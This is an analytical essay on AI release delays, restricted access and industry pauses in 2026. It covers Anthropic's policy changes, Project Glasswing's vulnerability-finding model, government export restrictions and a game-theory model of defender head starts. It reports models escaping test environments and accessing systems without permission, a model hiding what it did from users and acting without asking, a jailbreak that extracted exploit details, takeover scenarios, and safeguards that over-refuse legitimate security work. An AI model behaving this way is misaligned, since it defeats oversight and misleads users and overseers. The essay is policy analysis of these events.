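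In some circumstances, Anthropic will still delay models that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to try to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

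These commitments do not cover a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when a promise to wait would be hardest to keep and might matter most. In 1939 Joliot would accept secrecy only if every capable laboratory joined. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors has the same weakness as Joliot's condition, because a single careless company can release Anthropic from its duty to wait.

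Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published goals for its safety work, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and with reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If Anthropic decides to proceed despite high risks partly because rivals pose similar ones, it must explain the comparison and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The public may therefore get a better explanation of a risky decision, but the explanation does not provide more time to make the model safer.

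The policy also separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers have security that can withstand even very well-resourced attackers before they use AI that can automate major research. Anthropic promises ambitious security research projects, detailed monitoring of its own AI development and several other measures, but it does not guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard on its own.

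Critics disagreed about how much had been lost. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered AI companies' safety promises worthless. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the earlier policies were never adequate. She said in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that they focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current chatbots cause. In her view, Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

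The 2024 version of the promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk publicly. Version 3.0 turned this exception into the general approach. Anthropic withdrew the promise even though it admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound if rivals would ignore a pause. It is weaker if some of them are undecided, because a pause might then persuade them or give governments a reason to act. The company still lists setting an example as one way it hopes to influence the industry. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That freedom lets the company respond to new dangers, but it gives rivals less assurance than a binding promise would.

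Conditional delay continued after Anthropic retreated. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of Astra because its framework required stronger safeguards. This is some evidence that the practice no longer depends on Anthropic, which introduced it, though OpenAI wrote that rule for itself and could also change it.

### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett had proposed a remedy for the weakness of acting alone in September 2023, the month in which Anthropic first published its policy. Under their scheme of *coordinated pausing*, one developer's discovery would stop its competitors too:

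1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The developer or a third party alerts the other developers, who take the same precautions with similar models of their own.
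4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

In the two-developer game, both companies do best if they wait together, but a company that waits alone gets nothing. Coordinated pausing is meant to get them to wait together. Developers would pause only when a test reveals a sufficiently dangerous capability, which makes the scheme easier to justify than a general halt to AI development. They could not use it for models whose parameters they had already published, because they could no longer restrict access. The paper therefore advises participants not to release frontier models openly.

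The scheme could work in four ways. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require them to run tests and pause if they found dangerous capabilities.

A voluntary scheme would leave Anthropic's original problem largely unsolved, because a rival could still gain by continuing. An agreement would make a breach more obvious, but competitors that agree to withhold products may violate antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett suggest an independent auditor could avoid some of this difficulty by passing on warnings, so the companies would not have to deal with each other directly.

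An auditor could also discover failures that a developer would prefer to hide. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as failing, and which other models are similar enough that their developers must stop too. Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open. A competitor that has spent heavily on its own model would have a strong incentive to argue that it is different, and a developer might test less thoroughly if bad results could halt the whole industry. But a developer that does find a danger would be more willing to report it if it knew its rivals would also have to stop.

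In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that, across the industry, third parties ultimately decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether those developers' arguments are good enough, as in the legal version. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code do not go that far, and none of them requires a developer to stop because a competitor's model has failed a test.

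## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access in 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it defensively, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within three months, OpenAI was also limiting access to new models, and an American executive order had made early access for trusted partners part of government policy. By then the government was pressing both companies, which weakens the evidence that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic.

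### Defenders first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use it to search their own programs and open-source ones for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

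Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It wanted to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. A rival could copy this approach by giving access to defenders first and the public later. But Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work, just as OpenAI had set no threshold for releasing GPT-2.

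The model's abilities were easier to demonstrate than GPT-2's dangers. In one of Anthropic's tests, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked the fix for another flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was probably justified this time. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who had noticed that AI-written flaw reports suddenly became good about a month earlier. Models already on sale were evidently useful for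 this work too, so Anthropic was holding back only the most powerful tool.

Anthropic gave up the revenue it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone. It also gave partners $100 million in free credits, though providing that use cost the company less than the list price. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The delay also had a large direct benefit, because attackers could no longer use the flaws that partners fixed early. Under the break-even rule, D was high and C was moderate, so restricting access might have been worthwhile even if no rival ever copied it.

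On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic made its clearest statement about norms in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), where it said it wanted the project to "spur institutions toward operating norms" suited to a world of cheap AI models with powerful cyber abilities. It was mainly addressing the people who write and run software, who would have to check, report and repair flaws much faster. In April it had invited its competitors, the other AI companies, to help set standards, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

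Only the April invitation depended on competitors' cooperation. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards. Software makers who had learned to patch faster would still be better off if that happened.

### Thousands of flaws, few patches

By 22 May Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to a company update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Outsiders could not check the total, because publishing the details would have helped attackers.

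Anthropic gave more information about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were serious. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but more than a third of the examined findings were minor or false. If the partners' 10,000 findings are unchecked model ratings, the true number would be nearer 6,000, although many partners may have checked theirs.

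Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched only 75 (14%). Most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period, and the company had probably missed some unannounced patches. But it admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

A head start protects users only if patches reach them before attackers get a similar model. Giving more organisations a tool for finding flaws does not add people to repair them. Companies could fix their own code faster than volunteers could fix theirs. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to repairing them.

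### The dispute over sharing findings

Partners in Project Glasswing agreed to confidentiality terms. In a letter to Amodei, Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that these terms prevented partners from warning others about the flaws they found. He wrote that a large hospital with access to Mythos Preview should be able to alert smaller hospitals that relied on similar software and might never get the model themselves.

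Anthropic loosened the terms in May. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, partners could now tell other companies' security teams, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public about vulnerabilities. Anthropic told teiss, a security news site, that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement and that partners had asked for confidentiality themselves. This is plausible, since a bank has good reason to keep an unpatched flaw quiet.

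The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *RELEASE* (2026), dated 18 May, presents the change as a response to his letter. However, Computing dates the letter to a Monday, and teiss reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new rules "last week". If both were writing in the same week, the change started before the letter arrived. In mid-May, 35 members of the U.S. House of Representatives also wrote to the National Cyber Director that over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched on the day it announced the project. MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026) reports that they wanted a voluntary scheme to give more defenders controlled access. Political pressure probably contributed to the change, but Gottheimer's letter alone may not have caused it.

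American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explained that JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could now formally pass on what it learned to community and regional banks, though it did not have to. TNW's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* noted that the 40 to 50 organisations inside the project still saw everything first, and that only wider direct access would remove this advantage. Gottheimer was already urging OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, to allow the same sharing in its own programme.

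### A public model with safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few of the project's partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that these are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for danger. When they block a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only something harmless.

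A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built the safeguards such a release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Testers must already have been working on Fable 5's safeguards by then, since the company says they spent thousands of hours on them in the weeks before the launch. Perhaps the final results arrived that week. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had passed a test or the company had lowered its requirements.

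The safeguards also blocked some of the people they were meant to protect. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's network during a test. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote in August that the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for models that block less. The programme is permanent and now has three levels of access. Members of Project Glasswing, which began as an emergency measure for about 50 organisations, moved into one of them.

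### What OpenAI copied

OpenAI's own scheme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a minor news site that relies on other outlets' reporting. In May the company added GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted users as the highest of three levels, above the ordinary public model and a version with looser filters for defensive work. A few days earlier, Altman had reportedly called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

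Mythos Preview may have hurried OpenAI, which introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber only a month later. But OpenAI was extending a programme it already had, and its chief executive had just mocked Anthropic's approach. OpenAI also sold the public a restricted version of its model, whereas the main feature of Anthropic's delay was that the public could at first buy no such version. In June Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by October it too had three levels of access. Judging by these similarities, Anthropic may have learned at least as much from OpenAI as OpenAI did from Anthropic. But three is a common number of levels, and both companies had the same problem to solve.

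### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar order because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, as PBS reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told federal agencies to design a voluntary procedure within 60 days:

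1. A developer asks the government whether a model has advanced enough cyber abilities to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests.
2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then releases it to other "trusted partners", whom it has chosen together with the government.

The executive order puts the 30 days before release to the partners, although news reports generally described them as coming before public release. It sets no time between the partners' access and the public's. The order therefore presupposes a stage of restricted access like Project Glasswing's, and gives the government access before the partners. A draft had allowed 90 days for the review. The final version cut this to 30 after industry representatives argued that it would slow down their products,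 according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic influenced the order. The company says it worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, which would mean the work began in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also traces the administration's new role as "industry gatekeeper" to the April announcement. But officials may have reacted to what Mythos Preview could do rather than to Anthropic's decision to withhold it. They might have acted even sooner if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April. The delay probably influenced the form of the order, particularly the trusted partners, more than it influenced whether there was an order at all.

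Classified tests make the new norm harder to copy, because a foreign developer, or a small American one that had not approached the government, could not find out which abilities called for restricted access. The 60 days ended on 1 August, and two days later the five senators wrote that many questions about how the order would work remained open.

### The government restricts Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

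On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not quickly check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a *jailbreak*, a way round the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that even its small, older Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration.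 Anthropic ran these tests itself, in response to a charge against it, but more than 50 security leaders also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in Virginia Business, *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026).

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but that also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, its own staff to help with testing, and computing power.

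Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that two White House offices next asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI announced a preview for a small group and said it was doing so "at their request". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its position voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's.

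OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had approved the release, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited the executive order as ruling out compulsory licensing, but the order states only that its section on frontier models does not authorise such licensing. The Commerce Department had used a different power against Anthropic.

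| Model | Restriction | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners only, from 7 April | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders only, from May | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals barred, so nobody had access at first, 12 to 30 June | The Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 | Small group of partners, 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request |

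OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 is poor evidence that it had accepted Anthropic's norm. The company cited the government as its reason, and it knew that officials had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier. It told DW, the German broadcaster, that such a process should not become the long-term default, and it ended the restriction within two weeks. Serious open-source flaws found with Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so a preview that short could have given defenders only a very small head start.

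The government's methods may have made voluntary restraint less attractive, because a company that announces a dangerous capability and holds the model back now has reason to fear that officials will take control of the release. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group in the House had asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment. The senators added that customers who could not rely on American models might switch to Chinese ones, to which few American rules would apply. Both the senators and Anthropic called for a law with clear standards.

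The dispute led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves to the attacker, and how easily others could discover it. The jailbreak that led to the directive would score low on at least the first criterion. Other developers could adopt such a scale more easily than they could adopt Anthropic's list of partners, and they and the government would know in advance what might justify withdrawing a model.

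### How long should the head start last?

Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical game to study decisions like Anthropic's. An AI developer picks a window, W. Defenders get the new model at once, and attackers get it W rounds later, when everyone else does. Until then the attackers use the previous model. Each round represents a week. The developer chooses the window that gives the highest value of

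defenders' welfare − (weekly cost of delay × W)

If W is zero, both sides get the model together. The developer can also withhold it from both for the game's full 48 weeks.

Defenders have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch exists, an attacker can also work backwards from it to find the flaw. Better models raise the chance that each attempt at a step succeeds. With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker has a 26% chance each week of turning a known flaw into an exploit, compared with 14% for Opus 4.6.

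The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. For a single flaw, the paper's estimates imply the following averages, if each side always takes the next step:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

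In the game, giving both sides the better model saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3, which doubles the attacker's lead. If only the defender gets it, the defender finishes first. The game's outcome therefore depends much more on the gap between the two sides' models than on how good the models are.

In the full game, with two flaws, when both sides get newer models, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. Defenders' losses fall only from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on one flaw that nobody has patched. Better models help defenders patch sooner, but the extra attacks cancel out nearly all of the benefit. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

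For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window is 24 weeks. It brings the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27 and is worth 3.48 to defenders. The paper sets the cost of delay at 0.05 a week, so the window costs the developer 1.2 and the net gain is 2.28.

In the version with only one flaw, the best restricted-release window for Mythos Preview is much shorter. Landolt and colleagues solved this version 150 times for each step between models, randomly varying the chances of success within their margins of uncertainty. The median window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks, and most results were between 9 and 15. Across the four steps from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, some period of restricted release was best in 80% to 95% of runs.

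Anthropic waited nine weeks before releasing Fable 5. That is at the short end of the range for one flaw and well under half of the best window for two flaws. The comparison is rough because, if Fable 5's safeguards worked, attackers still lacked most of the model's cyber abilities after nine weeks, and the head start continued.

The results also depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The chances of success are estimates from the language model GPT-5.1, which played a panel of five imaginary experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The estimates draw on real test results, but one model produced them all, so they are likely to share its mistakes. The figure of 80% to 95% reflects how much the five experts' estimates differed, which may be much less than how wrong they were. Landolt and colleagues chose the weekly penalty for delay themselves, from a range in which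 neither immediate release nor the longest possible wait was best. They accept that the game can identify a good strategy but not a precise duration.

The game does not include a rival developer. If a competitor released a similar model to everyone in week 10, attackers would have it that week, and the remaining 14 weeks of Anthropic's window would cost money and protect very little. A 24-week window would barely fit within Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months.

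Another assumption is that attackers never get the model early through theft, a leak or a dishonest employee. This becomes less realistic as the number of partners grows. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting the model get out, the chance that none did would be about 61% with 50 organisations and 13% with 200. Adding partners in June therefore helped more defenders but put their head start at greater risk. Anthropic required new partners to meet its security requirements, presumably for this reason.

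The game also includes at most three flaws, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands. Going from one flaw to two increased the best window from 12 weeks to 24, because a defender can work on only one flaw at a time. Open-source maintainers with a long queue of reports might need much longer, but competitors would probably have caught up by then.

### The gap between internal and public models

Landolt and colleagues want a gap between defenders and attackers. Restricted release also creates a gap between the developer and nearly everyone else, which AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues is dangerous. The essay comes from the group that wrote AI 2027, a fictional account of how AI might escape human control. Its author worries mainly about an AI system taking over, either for its own goals or on behalf of a few people.

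The argument is that developers usually use a model inside the company first, where it may help build its successor. If the model has harmful goals and does most of the research, it can pass those goals on to the successor. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may be too late, because the successor could appear safe, escape, or make itself too useful to withhold. A delay before public release therefore comes after the most dangerous step, which is internal use.

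The author thinks such a delay also makes that step more dangerous. The public and most politicians would not know what the newest systems could do, outside researchers could not study them, and a few companies would have abilities that nobody else had. Giving access to selected partners, as Anthropic did, loses most of the benefit of a public release. The author advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

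According to the essay, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since 24 February. The author tentatively believes that the company should have released the model soon after training. The concern about internal use had a practical basis. Axios reported that in early June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

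The author makes several concessions to the other side:

- Delay probably does reduce misuse in the short term. A company that was disciplined enough never to lead in public releases might even keep defenders permanently ahead, though at great expense.
- Public release lets competitors use a model for their own AI research or train their systems on its outputs. This speeds up the whole field and is "plausibly the biggest downside" of release.
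- A company can learn more about a model's goals by using it internally first, although the author would rather it did so in less sensitive work than AI research.
- Delaying public release may be a step towards delaying internal use as well. The author asks people who support it for this reason to admit that, at least to themselves.

The essay is weakest on Mythos Preview itself. Its author judges that the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. That may well be right, but an attack on hospitals or banks can still do great harm. When Anthropic announced the project, hardly anyone had patched the flaws the model had found. If Anthropic had released the model soon after training, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws. The author would reply that more defenders would have had it too, but equal access mostly favours the attacker in the game that Landolt and colleagues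 built.

Landolt and colleagues leave out what the developer does with the model during the window. The developer they describe loses a little each week and gains nothing from having the model to itself. A real developer can use those weeks to build the next model, so giving defenders a longer head start may also give the developer a longer head start over competitors and regulators. The company therefore gives up less by delaying, which makes the delay less convincing as a sacrifice.

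A developer could limit this second gap by restricting its own use of a new model while the public lacks access. For models that can do most or all of AI research, the author would prefer companies to release them publicly before using them for that research. Anthropic took a much smaller step in this direction in November 2026, when it promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

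## The pauses of autumn 2026

Anthropic's 14-day rule came at the end of a bad half-year for AI developers. During the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments, and some entered outside systems without permission (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown.

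Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work. OpenAI did so mainly because something had gone wrong. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay, which it offered as an example to others.

### OpenAI stops after incidents

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It used the pause, which covered models meant for release, to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI said the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later *Path to Astra*.

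In September an internal OpenAI model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes. Days later OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.1 Astra was not part of the September pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had done worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for being open about the decision to pull the model, but reported that Altman had described it as part of the "normal course" of business.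 OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it in later versions.

Altman's description seems fair. Withholding a product because it is worse than the previous one is quality control, and rivals had little need for an example of that. The September pause was more unusual because it stopped training and evaluation inside the company. But OpenAI set no public threshold for ending it, so a rival that wanted to follow its example could not tell what OpenAI required before resuming. Around the end of November, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* still described it as unclear whether the pause had ended. OpenAI did offer an outline, which others could adopt, of how a developer might argue that it is safe enough to begin training a new model.

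OpenAI gave its pause a wider purpose only on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and used the pause to argue for shared standards. Similarly, Anthropic explained its delay of the first Claude in 2023, as the delay was ending.

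### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already called on the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*), which had sharply sped up progress since the summer. His second was the July incident in which OpenAI models broke into another company's network. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of models with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

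People had suggested pausing AI since 2023, but Amodei thought a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to show the faults that mattered and nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. By 2026, he considered the models a "gold mine of insight" and believed that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The other two steps depended on other people, and competitors would need an exemption from American antitrust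 law before they could discuss limits, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

These *embedded evaluators* would have desks, badges and company computers, and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Infobae called this a serious measure that no other laboratory had taken, but objected that letting people watch is not the same as slowing down. That is true, although evaluators could also help with a delay, because they might be able to tell when the company would otherwise have acted, which outsiders usually cannot.

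Anthropic had asked for a law on evaluators before it admitted any under this promise. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal, which would have required large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. It included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not pick a lenient one.

### What Anthropic held back

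In November Anthropic put off several things at once.

| What Anthropic put off | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | From November to January, or later if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers meet the standard it thinks more capable models require |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
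| Using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training each model |

Press reports often conflated these measures. Johnson, for example, wrote that the six-week delay applied to the latest model's public release, but it applies to the start of training. The pause in releases has no date. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* distinguishes the measures and notes that Anthropic had also restricted its staff's use of a model.

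Only the 14-day wait is a rule that another developer could adopt unchanged, because it has a starting point, a length and an exemption for safety research. But Anthropic decides whether a model "advances the frontier of capabilities" and therefore whether the rule applies. The delays to pretraining and release end when Anthropic is satisfied, and it has not published criteria for ending either delay.

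The wait does less than its length suggests, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose they would work *s* times as fast with the new one. In a wait of *W* days they do work that would have taken *W/s* days with the new model, so the wait costs them

W − W/s

days. The speeds in this table are invented.

| Speed of research with the new model | Time lost in a 14-day wait | In a 60-day wait | In a 90-day wait |
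|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI. One new model probably adds less to that pace than a year's models did together, so the first row may be closest to the present. If so, the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back only a few days per model.

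The two-week wait would slow development more as AI took over more of the research. That is useful in a speed limit, and it fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would also give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor, no matter how much the model would speed up the work. Without the wait, a model with harmful goals could start influencing the next one the day its own training ended.

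### Practising a rule before asking for it as law

Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. In part two of the essay, he presented Anthropic's measures as evidence that the company believes in his proposed principles and as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework".

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) sets out the five principles. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones. Every leading developer would admit embedded evaluators. The waiting period would limit self-improvement. The law would also slow frontier progress more generally, either by capping the computing power used to make models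 more capable or by stopping models that cross a capability threshold without better safeguards. Amodei prefers thresholds because they give companies a reason to develop safer technology.

Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research on AI's risks could take decades to mature, and that companies should meanwhile adopt rough commitments, look for problems and revise them, much as they develop their products. He wrote that policymakers could encourage this instead of choosing between detailed regulation now and waiting for the research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September 2026 Amodei likewise wanted companies to set voluntary standards while lawmakers worked on binding ones, which would take longer.

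Anthropic's trial could show, for example, whether researchers can separate safety work from work on capabilities. The exemption depends on that distinction, which a lawmaker would have trouble drafting from scratch. Competitors would also find it harder to tell Congress that a waiting period is unworkable if Anthropic has been observing one. A company that already bears part of a rule's burden has good reason to want a law that makes its rivals bear it too. In the two-developer game, such a law would supply the penalty that keeps either side from releasing early.

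The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days could work against Amodei, though. Legislators looking for a wait that the industry has shown it can tolerate would find 14 days and could settle on that. The trial also provides little evidence about a wait four to six times as long. Lawmakers who borrowed from Anthropic's earlier safety policy took the duty to publish a framework and mostly left out the duty to wait, so they might again choose the less demanding option.

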